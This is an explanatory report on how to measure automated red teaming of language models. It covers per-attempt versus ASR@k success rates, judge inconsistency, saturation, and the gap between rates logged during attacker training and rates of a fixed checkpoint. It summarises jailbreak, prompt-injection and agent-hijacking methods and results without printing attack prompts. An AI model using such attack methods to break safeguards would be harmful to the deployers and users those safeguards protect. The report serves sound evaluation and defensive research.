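# Evaluation metrics for automated red teaming: performance during training and performance in use

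## What an automated red-teaming system does and what it produces

Automated red teaming uses one AI system to search for inputs that make another AI system misbehave. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the term "red teaming" to American military simulations of the 1960s that were meant to anticipate Soviet threats. Developers of language models adopted the practice to find faults before their users do. At first people wrote the attacks, and *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 of them. Because people are slow and expensive, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a second language model to write the attacks. The scale has since grown considerably, and *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes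 an attacker that OpenAI trained with roughly as much computation as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model.

Automated red-teaming systems produce many success rates, which are easy to misread because many attackers learn as they run. A rate measured while the attacker is still learning combines results from many versions of it, whereas a rate measured afterwards covers a single version.

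### One pass through the loop

The target is the AI system under test, which may be a chatbot, with or without external filters, or an agent that reads email and runs commands. The attacker is the model or search procedure that writes inputs meant to make the target misbehave. Each attack has a goal, which is one specified misbehaviour, such as disclosing a customer's phone number. A judge decides whether the target's response contains that misbehaviour. The judge can be a language model, a trained classifier, a person, or a rule that checks for a forbidden string.

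Someone has to write the goals, but a second model can do much of that work. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) starts with a goal in ordinary words, which a large language model expands into specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and a rubric for the judge.

*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes the next steps, based on a bank's tests of its own guardrails. In each round, the program draws four goals and the attacker writes twelve attacks for each. The program sends the 48 attacks to the target, and the judge scores each response for how far it complied with policy. The attacker's reward is one minus that score. The program then discards near-duplicates and failed measurements, adjusts the attacker's weights once, reloads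 the attacker and starts the next round.

Fifty rounds of this produce 2,400 attacks, generated by as many as fifty successive versions of the attacker. None of the attacks come from the version left after the last adjustment.

A checkpoint is a copy of the attacker saved at one point in its training. To find out what the attacker could do after round 20 or round 50, an evaluator has to load the checkpoint from that round and have it write new attacks.

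Some loops do more work within a single attempt. GPT-Red can try drafts on the target, read the responses and revise before submitting. Wallace and colleagues discard the drafts and score only the final submission, which earns no reward if it breaks the rules about what a realistic attacker could alter. One "attack" in their figures may therefore involve many queries to the target. Every figure also depends on the judge. When Liu and colleagues checked early results by hand, they found that the rewards had overstated the number of real breaches.

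### How the attacker learns, and why it repeats itself

In reinforcement learning, the attacker learns from scores rather than from examples of correct attacks. It writes several attacks, the judge scores the responses, and the training step makes the better-scoring attacks more probable and the others less so. Liu and colleagues compare each attack only with the others for the same goal. They subtract the group's average reward from the attack's reward and divide the result by the group's standard deviation plus 0.1. If one attack in twelve earns a reward of 1 and the other eleven earn 0, the successful attack gets a value of about +2.4 and each failed attack gets about −0.2. The sign of the value determines whether training makes the attack more or less probable, and its size determines how strongly.

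The probabilities with which the attacker writes each possible input make up its policy, π. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write out the usual training objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(y) - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|z)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|z)\big)\right]$$

Here z is the instruction that the attacker receives, x is the attack it writes, y is the target's response, and R(y) is the judge's score for how unwanted that response is. The remaining term penalizes the attacker for drifting from the starting model, π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, is zero when the attacker writes exactly as π_ref would and grows as the two differ more, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the attacks close to natural language, since without it the attacker may end up writing gibberish.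 Perez and colleagues trained with such a penalty in 2022, and Liu and colleagues still use one.

The formula does not account for what the attacker has already written, so the hundredth copy of a working attack gets the same reward as the first.

The way training climbs towards the objective adds to the effect. Suppose that two attacks always succeed, that everything else fails, and that the starting model writes the first attack 10% of the time and the second 1% of the time. In the simplest case each attack has one adjustable weight, and training follows the slope of the expected reward. The push on an attack's weight is then

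$$\pi(x)\,\big(r(x) - \bar r\big),$$

its own probability times the margin of its expected reward r(x) over the average reward. The average here is 0.11, so the two pushes are 0.089 and 0.0089. The attacks are equally good, yet the commoner one gains ten times as fast, simply because the attacker tries it more often. An attack that it never happens to try gets no push upwards at all.

The drift penalty works against this, up to a point. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) treats training with the penalty as approximating a fixed target distribution, proportional to π_ref(x|z)·exp(r(x)/β). Under this distribution, the two equally good attacks would keep their original ratio of ten to one. But when β is 0.1, an expected score half a point higher multiplies an attack's probability relative to another's by e⁵, or about 148. In theory, the penalty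 therefore preserves variety among equally good attacks but little other variety. In practice, it seems to preserve less than one would like. Hong and colleagues found that a higher β produced more varied but weaker attacks, and that no setting produced attacks that were both varied and strong.

*Diversity seeking techniques for red teaming large language model* addresses the cause more directly, using a filter that withholds the reward for prompts the attacker has already discovered. The attacker then has to find new prompts to be rewarded.

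### Four kinds of attacker

The simplest attacker that needs no training is a language model that is prompted to write attacks while its weights stay fixed. *AutoPI* (2026) is a current example. It works through a fixed catalogue of techniques for prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Prompted attackers are also the natural baseline for trained ones. Padmakumar and colleagues' starting model succeeded in 33.89% of its attacks on the goals that training covered, and their best trained checkpoint succeeded in 85%.

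*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested several models that had their refusals removed but no further training as attackers. These models succeeded on between 10.8% and 52.5% of the goals in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% to 90% for the attackers the team trained.

A search procedure produces attacks but does not improve the attacker, so it must start over for each new goal. The survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) describes these procedures by the space of texts they search, the goal that guides them, and the operation that turns one candidate into the next. Genetic algorithms, which *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) lists among the early methods, apply random mutations to a population of test cases.

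A trained generator applies what it learned from one goal to another. Bullwinkel and colleagues first train theirs against a target with fixed weights. They later alternate between updating the attacker and the target, ten steps at a time, which makes it the fourth kind, an attacker trained together with its target. GPT-Red is also this kind, since it trained against a varied population of defenders that were learning too. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the attacker, target and judge together.

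Some systems don't fit neatly into one category. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) puts the learning in a separate model that chooses the attacker's instructions. GPT-Red is a trained attacker that also searches within each attempt. To interpret a success rate, readers need to know what was still changing while the attacks were being generated: the attacker's weights, its instructions, the target, or nothing.

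### Three products

Often the user wants the attacks themselves. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) presents automated red teaming as a way to discover and patch weaknesses in a browser agent before criminals exploit them. It hardly matters for this purpose which version of the attacker found a weakness. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model with an official toxicity rate of 0% on an existing set of prompts. That count may be too high, because the sample responses in their paper are polite, puzzled replies to harmless questions, and the classifier gave one of them a 94% probability of being toxic.

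A second product is the attacker itself. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) aim for an attacker that can generate many different successful attacks rather than just one. Here the user receives a checkpoint, which someone has to choose. Padmakumar and colleagues kept the one with the highest success on a separate validation set, though success on some unfamiliar goals had peaked earlier in training. Checkpoints can also be shared, as when Bullwinkel and colleagues obtained those of a rival attacker, SEMA, from its developers and ran them on their own tests.

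GPT-Red's best-known result is about the attacker in this sense. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that it succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, against 13% for human testers. Training does not account for the whole gap, since an untrained GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans with a single attack and did much better once it could test drafts on the target, as GPT-Red could.

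The third product is a judgement about the target, and the attacker is used only to measure it. The same announcement gives a failure rate of 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the user's own message. This very low rate is good evidence of resistance to GPT-Red, but because OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, it is weaker evidence of resistance to an attacker that uses different methods.

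Results from training and from use can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A bank trains an attacker for 50 rounds of 48 attacks each. Of the 2,400 attacks in the log, 600 succeed, and merging near-copies leaves 90 distinct successes. The bank then uses the final checkpoint to write five new attacks for each of 40 new goals. Of these 200 attacks, 80 succeed, and 30 of the 40 goals have at least one successful attack.

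The engineer patching the chatbot needs the 90. A colleague who hopes to use the attacker on next year's chatbot needs the 80 out of 200, or 40%. The manager deciding whether to release the chatbot needs the 30 goals out of 40, but a better attacker might have broken the other ten. The training log also gives a success rate with no extra work, 600 out of 2,400, or 25%, but none of the three people has much use for it.

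### Two senses of deployment

"Deployment" usually means releasing the target to the public. Perez and colleagues use it this way when they call large language models difficult to deploy, as does OpenAI when it says it keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys. But deploying an attacker means using it after it has been trained. Wallace and colleagues use "deploy" in both senses in a single paper.

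An attacker's training can end before or after its target is released. After GPT-Red finished training, it wrote attacks used to train GPT-5.6, which had not yet been released. Another team might run a finished attacker against a product that has been on sale for a year. In this report, an attacker is "in use" when its training has ended and someone runs it with fixed weights to write attacks, whether or not the target has been released.

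## What an attack success rate measures

In the bank's test of its final checkpoint, 40% of the attacks succeeded, and at least one attack succeeded for 75% of the goals. Researchers call both figures the attack success rate, or ASR. Both describe the test fairly, but if one bank publishes the first figure and a competitor publishes the second, readers will probably conclude that the competitor's chatbot is easier to break, even if the two chatbots are identical.

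### The probability behind the figure

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) treats an attack success rate as an estimate, like the result of a clinical trial. If 65% of the patients on a new drug survive for three years, that figure is an estimate of the three-year survival probability among patients outside the trial, which is what doctors want to know. The quantity being estimated is called the estimand. In a red-teaming test, the estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds, which has no definite value until the tester has specified the goals, the attacks, the target's settings and what counts as success.

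The goals matter because some are much easier to achieve than others. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on an agent powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Planted instructions succeeded 57% of the time on average over five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Success rates on individual tasks ranged from well below 57% to well above it, so a different mix of the same tasks would have given a different average. Chouldechova and colleagues see a similar problem when researchers compare kinds of harm. A model may seem weaker on adult content than on hate speech only because the prompts about adult content were easier.

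The tester has to specify how the attacker produces attacks, what it may know about the target and how many tries it gets. The target's settings include its system prompt, maximum response length and temperature, which controls how much its output varies for the same input. The success criterion defines which responses count as misbehaviour, and the judge applies that criterion, often imperfectly.

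A model's failure rate therefore depends on how the model is tested as well as on the model itself. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a change in the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model or the sampling will change the number even if the model stays the same.

### Attempts, goals and texts

Suppose an attacker writes one new attack for goal g and the program sends it once. Let p_g be the probability that the attack succeeds. This probability accounts for randomness in which attack the attacker writes, in how the target responds and, with some judges, in how the judge rules. A test can produce at least four different rates.

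| Rate | How to compute it | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | Successful attempts divided by all attempts | The average of p_g, with more weight on goals that received more attempts |
| Per goal, one attempt (ASR@1) | Share of goals that fall to a single new attack | The plain average of p_g over goals |
| Per goal, any of k attempts (ASR@k) | Share of goals that fall to at least one of k new attacks | The average, over goals, of the chance that at least one of k attacks succeeds |
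| Per individual attack | Share of successes when the same text goes out repeatedly | The chance that this particular text succeeds |

If every goal gets the same number of attempts, the per-attempt rate and ASR@1 have the same expected value, so the bank's 40% estimates both. The two measures differ when a program keeps trying each goal until it succeeds. Suppose half the goals have a p_g of 0.5 and the other half 0.1. The easy goals take two attempts on average and the hard ones ten. The log will then contain about two successes for every twelve attempts, a per-attempt rate of 17%, although the average p_g is 30%.

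ASR@k suits a determined attacker, who can ask again after a refusal and may need only one success. Some papers call it "Top-1", but Chouldechova and colleagues found that *GPTFuzzer*, by Yu, Lin and colleagues, uses "Top-1" for the success rate of the single best attack template across all goals. If two templates each succeed on a different half of the goals, the success rate is 100% when a success by either template counts, but 50% for the best single template.

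The success rate of an individual attack is the least familiar of the four measures. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 384 different attacks and sent each one 50 times, word for word, to a simulated application that also ran on GPT-4o. They call an attack's chance of success its discoverability. Many of the attacks had success rates near zero, while a smaller group succeeded much more often. Sending each attack once would estimate the same average, so the repeated trials add information about how much success rates vary between attacks.

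The spread of success rates across attacks matters when a tester sends the same attack more than once. Suppose two attackers each have a 10% chance of success with a new attack on the same goal. Every attack by the first attacker works 10% of the time. About 10% of the second attacker's attacks always work, and the rest never do. Eight new attacks from either attacker have a 57% chance of at least one success. If the tester instead takes one attack from each attacker and sends it eight times, the chance is still 57% for the first attacker but only 10% for the second. A report of ASR@k should therefore state whether the k attempts were new attacks or copies of one.

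Part of the variation between copies may come from the judge. Freenor and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the judge, at a temperature of 1, so it could score similar responses differently. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) show in *The Great Pretender* how large this effect can be. They reverse ASR@k by counting an attack as successful only if it passes all k evaluations. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The rate for PAIR, a method in which one model keeps refining its attacks on another, fell from 96% to 80%. The decline vanished when they set the judge's temperature to 0, so in these tests it came from the judge's inconsistency rather than from unreliable attacks.

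### From one attempt to many

If the attempts at one goal are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The chance of at least one success grows quickly with the number of attempts, even when p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is small. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that succeeds 1% of the time. Over 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60%, although the chance for each attempt is still 1%.

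The formula applies to a single goal. To get ASR@k for a set of n goals, one has to apply it to each goal and then take the average:

$$\text{ASR@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{g=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_g)^k\right].$$

ASR@k should be calculated for each goal and then averaged. Putting the mean success rate into the formula gives the wrong answer whenever the goals differ in difficulty and k is more than one. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2 on half the goals and p = 0 on the other half, so the mean is 0.10. The probability that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 0.83, for a goal in the first half and zero for a goal in the second, so ASR@8 is 0.42. Putting the mean into the formula gives 1 − 0.9⁸, or 0.57.

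The shortcut treats every goal as slightly vulnerable, which implies that the attacker eventually succeeds at all of them. In the example, the attacker never succeeds at half of the goals, and later attempts at the easy goals mostly repeat earlier successes. After 50 attempts, the true figure is 0.50, but the shortcut gives 0.99.

CAISI's tests show the same effect. When its staff tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate over the five tasks rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to practically 100%.

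The differences between goals also determine how ASR@k grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines attacks on frontier models with 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The paper measures the shortfall from certain success as the negative logarithm of the success rate. For each request, this shortfall shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula implies. For the average over requests, it shrank far more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because some requests had very small chances of success and needed many attempts.

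Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this pattern to make predictions in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that p_g follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals still unbroken after k attempts is then roughly proportional to k^(−a), where a depends on how many goals have a p_g close to zero. If a is 0.4, doubling the number of attempts breaks about a quarter of the remaining goals.

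A tester who has stored enough attempts doesn't need such a model. If c of the n stored attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random k of them include at least one success is exactly

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If one of the bank's five attacks on a goal succeeded, this gives 0.40 for two attempts. Putting the observed rate of one in five into the earlier formula gives 0.36, which is slightly too low.

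When k is larger than n, the exact expression no longer applies, and the observed rates predict ASR@k poorly. If a goal's true success probability is one in 500, 100 attempts will usually all fail. Its observed rate is then zero, and the formula predicts that no attempt will ever succeed. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per goal to predict ASR@1000. Predictions from the observed rates missed the measured value by 12.04 percentage points on average, and those from the Beta distribution by 1.66. However, the Beta distribution assumes that every goal can be achieved with enough attempts, so its predictions always approach 100% as k grows. They would be wrong for the invented target above, half of whose goals are impossible.

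All of this requires k attempts that really differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a set of tests that made a hundred attempts per goal but didn't meet this requirement. The tests used one attack text per goal, and the target ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The responses to each text differed only because of small irregularities in how the software grouped requests for processing, so they were effectively one attempt recorded a hundred times. The paper recommends counting the distinct responses for each goal and dividing by the number of attempts. In the paper's main results, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low ratio reveals copies, but the attempts may not be independent even when the ratio is high, because a model can word the same refusal in a hundred ways.

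### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for using success rates to compare the safety of targets or the strength of attackers. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands must be worth comparing. A doctor would not compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, however many patients took part. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must accurately measure its estimand. Accurate measurement is not enough if the estimand is poorly chosen. One could define misbehaviour as any response that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly without learning anything about safety.

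Their main case comes from *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), in which Huang, Gupta and colleagues compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The paper's own method, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings the target uses to generate its response. The other, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Generation Exploitation scored 0.89 and Greedy Coordinate Gradient scored 0.31, and Huang and colleagues concluded that their method was more effective.

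But the two methods had very different numbers of attempts. For Generation Exploitation, the team collected eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed only that one. The rival method ran for 500 search steps, after which the team generated a single response to the final string. The 0.89 is therefore close to an ASR@392, whereas the 0.31 is a rate for one attempt. If each attempt at a goal has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have tried 392 of the 500 strings that the search produced. They do not claim that the rival method would have won, and the published figures are not enough to tell.

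They also tested whether the settings themselves had made the target more vulnerable, by collecting 49 responses per goal at each setting. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts (ASR@49) rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many goals harder but raised the success rate of others from practically zero to slightly above it. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average single-attempt rate, but ASR@49 rose because 48 extra attempts greatly increase the chance of success on a goal whose single-attempt rate is just above zero.

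If repetition has such a large effect, a new attack method ought to beat repetition alone. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods, which try to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The methods had about 50 tries per goal, but the baseline of unmodified prompts had only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the study's 160 prompts, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In the original study, the baseline for this model was 31%, the best jailbreak method reached 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

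The 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, so Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing them directly, although they expect the judges to agree in most cases. A test by Nguyen and colleagues gives reason to be less confident of that agreement. They sent 50 unmodified requests to the same model 100 times each, at the more ordinary temperature of 0.8. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% according to a check for refusal phrases and 80% according to a classifier from Huang and colleagues' work, which Chouldechova's team had also used. It was 50% according to a stricter language-model judge, and about 42% when one of the researchers read the responses informally. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that contained words from the request. A temperature of 2.0 probably produces more of these, so the 0.83 might be much lower under a stricter judge.

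The argument about repetition still holds. On a single try, none of the three automated judges recorded any success for the unmodified requests on this model, so 42% is a large increase. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether repeated sampling uncovers harmful behaviour that safety training has only made less likely, or mainly gives the judge more nonsense to misread. The reading by hand favours the first explanation, but it was one person's subjective impression.

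The 160 prompts also partly fail the validity condition because some are not harmful. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found one that would clearly break the policy if the model complied, seven borderline cases and two that would not break it. A model that answers such prompts has not necessarily misbehaved, even if the judge counts the answer as a successful attack. Judges can also distort a comparison if they make more mistakes on one target than on another.

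Giving both attackers the same number of attempts makes their success rates comparable, but which attacker does better may still depend on that number. Feng and colleagues compared an attacker trained to write suffixes with a simple program that randomly changes letters and capitals. The trained attacker did better against GPT-4.1-mini on one attempt, but the simple program was ahead by 15 attempts. Such a reversal can occur even without sampling error. Suppose one attacker has a 20% chance of success per attempt on half the goals and none on the rest, while another has a 5% chance per attempt on every goal. With one attempt, the first has an average success rate of 10% and the second 5%, but the second overtakes the first at the thirteenth attempt and stays ahead.

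Nguyen and colleagues report a larger reversal on another model, Vicuna. A method that rewrites the request, with up to 25 responses per goal, beat a method based on fictional scenarios, with one response per goal, 64% to 32%. When both had at most five responses per goal, the fictional-scenario method won 66% to 16%. But the team had also cut the rewriting method from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

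### Saturation

ASR@k never falls as k increases, and it no longer distinguishes between attackers once they have all reached 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, with HarmBench's own classifier as the judge, the three attackers in Feng and colleagues' study had similar ASR@1000 values of 100%, 98.66% and 97.55%. But the attacker with the 98.66% score needed 320 attempts per goal to reach 95%, while the one with the 97.55% score needed 484, about 50% more. This difference is substantial where attempts cost money or risk detection.

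Saturation hides differences between targets too. If one target fails on 5% of attempts at every goal and another on 1%, the second is five times as resistant on a single attempt, but after 500 attempts the rates are 1.00 and 0.99. Kaur argues more generally that an attack procedure is informative only if it succeeds more often on unsafe models than on safe ones. A procedure that breaks both kinds 90% of the time provides no evidence about whether a given model is safe. The judge alone can also cause saturation. If it wrongly counts one refusal in a hundred as a success, ASR@392 will be about 0.98 for a target that refuses every time.

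One remedy is to report success at several values of k, including small ones, and another is to report how many attempts success takes. *Depth, Not Breadth* computes the expected position of the first success if the stored attempts came in random order, which is (n + 1)/(c + 1) for c successes in n attempts. With four successes in 100 attempts, for example, the first should come at about the twentieth attempt. The paper takes the median over goals with at least one success, so an attacker that quickly breaks a few easy goals and fails on all the others would look very efficient. A report should give the share of goals broken alongside this median.

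### Failures that need no rate

Chouldechova and colleagues do not apply their argument to red teaming that serves only to show that a failure exists or to find kinds of failure that nobody had thought of. If an attack makes the bank's chatbot disclose a customer's phone number, the engineer can start on a patch without knowing how many other attacks would do the same.

Kaur goes further and argues that a single reproduced failure can establish whether the target is capable of the misbehaviour at all, which a clean test cannot do. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the procedure would report such a failure by mistake. If it would do so 1% of the time, a reproduced finding makes the odds that the target is capable of the misbehaviour 100 times higher. A clean test hardly changes those odds when the failure is rare, because the test would probably have missed it anyway. But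 one failure doesn't show how often customers will run into the problem. If the bank later wants to claim that its patched chatbot is safer than the old one, it will need two rates that meet both conditions.

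## Success during training and success of a fixed attacker

The formulas for repeated attempts assume that an attacker's chance of success at a given goal stays the same from one attempt to the next, but during training that chance changes with every update. In the bank's log of 2,400 attacks, 25% succeeded, but perhaps no version of the attacker had that success rate. The rate may have risen from near zero to near 50%, or peaked early and then fallen.

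### Four rates from one training run

Let π₀ denote the untrained attacker and π_t the attacker after t updates. In a run of T updates, versions π₀ to π_{T−1} generate the training attacks. The team keeps the final checkpoint, π_T.

Let p_g(π, M) be the chance that one new attack by attacker π succeeds at goal g against target M. The success rate at update t is the average of this chance over the training goals G:

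$$s_t=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim G}\big[p_g(\pi_t,M_t)\big].$$

The target has a subscript because some programs train it alongside the attacker. The whole-run rate pools every attack in the log. If π_t wrote n_t attacks, the expected value of the whole-run rate is

$$W=\frac{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} n_t\,s_t}{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} n_t},$$

so each version counts in proportion to the number of attacks it wrote. The fixed-attacker rate belongs to a single checkpoint, which writes fresh attacks while its weights stay the same:

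$$F_t=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim G^*}\big[p_g(\pi_t,M^*)\big].$$

The evaluator chooses the goals G* and the target M*, which may differ from those used in training. Most users receive the last checkpoint, so they need F_T. Some teams instead keep the checkpoint with the highest measured success on a validation set. The best checkpoint's rate is its F_t, which must be measured in a new test because the highest of many measured scores is usually partly due to luck.

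The whole-run rate can differ from the final checkpoint's rate for two separate reasons. They become visible if one adds and subtracts s_T, the rate that the final checkpoint would achieve if it wrote one more round of training attacks:

$$F_T-W=(s_T-W)+(F_T-s_T).$$

The term s_T − W is the effect of averaging over earlier versions of the attacker. The term F_T − s_T is the effect of changing the conditions, such as the goals or the target.

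The counts n_t should include every attack written. The bank's program discards near-duplicates as it runs, and a rate computed after such a step measures success among distinct attacks only. If 40 of 100 attacks succeed but 30 of the successful ones are near-copies of one text, merging the copies leaves 11 successes among 71 attacks, or 15%.

### How the ranking of two attackers can reverse

Suppose attackers A and B each train for five phases and write 1,000 attacks per phase. Each attacker's success rate is constant within a phase, and its final checkpoint has the same rate as the fifth phase. The goals, the target and the sampling settings never change, so any difference between an attacker's success rate over the whole run and its final rate comes only from averaging across phases.

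| Attacker | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 4 | Phase 5 | Whole run | Final checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5% | 15% | 40% | 60% | 24.4% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 30% | 45% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 31% | 10% | 45% |

B has the higher whole-run rate, but its final checkpoint succeeds only a sixth as often as A's.

Late changes separate the two rates most, because most of the log already exists when they happen. If c_t is the share of the run's attacks written by versions up to and including π_t, the effect of averaging is

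$$s_T-W=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\,(s_{t+1}-s_t).$$

A's final rate exceeds its whole-run rate by 35.6 percentage points. Its last gain, from 40% to 60%, came after it had written 80% of its attacks, so it accounts for 0.8 × 20 = 16 of those points. The previous gain, from 15% to 40%, came after 60% of the attacks and accounts for another 0.6 × 25 = 15. B's final rate is 21 points below its whole-run rate, mostly because of the collapse in the fifth phase.

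The whole-run rate also depends on when training stops. If A continues for five more phases at 60%, its whole-run rate rises to 42.2%. If B continues for five more at 10%, its whole-run rate falls to 20.5%. This reverses the whole-run ranking, even though neither attacker has changed since the fifth phase. More training at a constant rate slowly brings the whole-run rate closer to the final one. A would need 31 extra phases at 60% before its whole-run rate came within five points of its true rate.

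Averaging over only the last few updates partly fixes the problem. Over the last two phases, A averages 50% and B 20%, which ranks them correctly but still misstates both final rates.

B's higher whole-run rate is an advantage for someone who only wants the attacks produced in training. After five phases, B's log contains 1,550 successes and A's contains 1,220, though either log may include duplicates. But if the final checkpoints go on to write new attacks, A gains 60 successes per hundred and B gains 10, so A overtakes B after 660 attacks each. If B's team had saved and used the second-phase checkpoint, which had a 45% success rate, A would need 2,200 attacks to catch up.

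### Scoring the whole run

An early and clear case of whole-run scoring dates from 2024. Hong and colleagues measure what they call quality as

$$\text{Quality}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[R(y_i)\ge\tau\big].$$

N is the number of attacks that the attacker writes throughout training, R(y_i) is the classifier's toxicity score for the response to attack i, and τ is the score at which a response counts as toxic. N was 100,000 when the target had to continue film reviews and 40,000 when it had to follow instructions. The paper introduces quality as a property of the red-team model, but the formula describes the whole training process, so there is no reason to expect the final checkpoint to succeed at the published rate.

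Whole-run scoring fits the paper's stated aim of finding as many effective attacks as possible, but it works less well for ranking attackers. Two of the baselines were language models that Hong and colleagues prompted but did not train. The whole-run rate and the fixed-attacker rate are the same for an attacker that never changes, but the trained attackers' scores include everything they wrote before they had learned much. If their success rose during training, the comparison with the untrained baselines understates how good they were by the end.

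The rule for ending the runs also affects the scores. Hong and colleagues trained all the competing attackers for the same length, set by when the fastest learner had kept its average reward above 0.9 for ten epochs in a row. This is fair in that every method gets the same number of attempts, but it makes a method's score depend partly on which other methods take part. A faster competitor would have ended all the runs sooner, and the slower learners would have lost the part of the log in which they were probably most successful.

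On the instruction-following tasks, the curiosity-driven attacker had the highest quality, and Hong and colleagues suggest that better exploration helped it find effective attacks. They may well be right, but a score over the whole training run cannot distinguish an attacker that learned sooner from one that ended up stronger.

*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) kept this way of scoring, with 256 attacks at each of 2,000 steps, or 512,000 per run. Its attacker only has to keep the average harmfulness score of the responses above a set level, not maximize it, and is otherwise rewarded mainly for variety. The program gives harmfulness more weight when the average falls below the level and less when it rises above it. These corrections arrive slightly late, so the average repeatedly rises above and falls below the level.

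With the level set at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the whole-run success rates were 48.5%, 68.6% and 86.9%, so the method controls the average well. However, the success rate of a single checkpoint depends on whether the team saved it at the top or the bottom of a wave. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep using the attacker. Zhao and colleagues regard the waves as useful, because they push the attacker towards new topics and because the main output of the method is data, not the attacker.

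Zhao and colleagues also use whole-run rates to match methods before comparing how varied their attacks are. In the middle group, the curiosity-driven method had a rate of 69.2% and their own method had 68.6%. These similar rates make the two logs comparable, but the final checkpoints may differ in strength. For example, an attacker with a steady success rate of 24.4% would match attacker A on this measure.

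### What else changes when training ends

In the example of A and B, the conditions stayed the same. In practice, several of them usually change between training and use.

An attacker usually trains on the same goals many times, but users mostly care about new ones. If it learns approaches that work only for the goals it has practised, as it may, it will succeed more often in training than in use. Success on new goals can also peak early, as it did for some goals in Padmakumar and colleagues' training.

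The sampling temperature may change as well, which can change the success rate even when the attacker's weights stay the same. Suppose the attacker has only two attacks, one that always works and one that never does. At a temperature of 1, it chooses the working attack 80% of the time, or odds of four to one. At a temperature of 2, the odds shrink to their square root, two to one, and the success rate drops to 67%. At 0.5, the odds are squared to sixteen to one, and the success rate rises to 94%.

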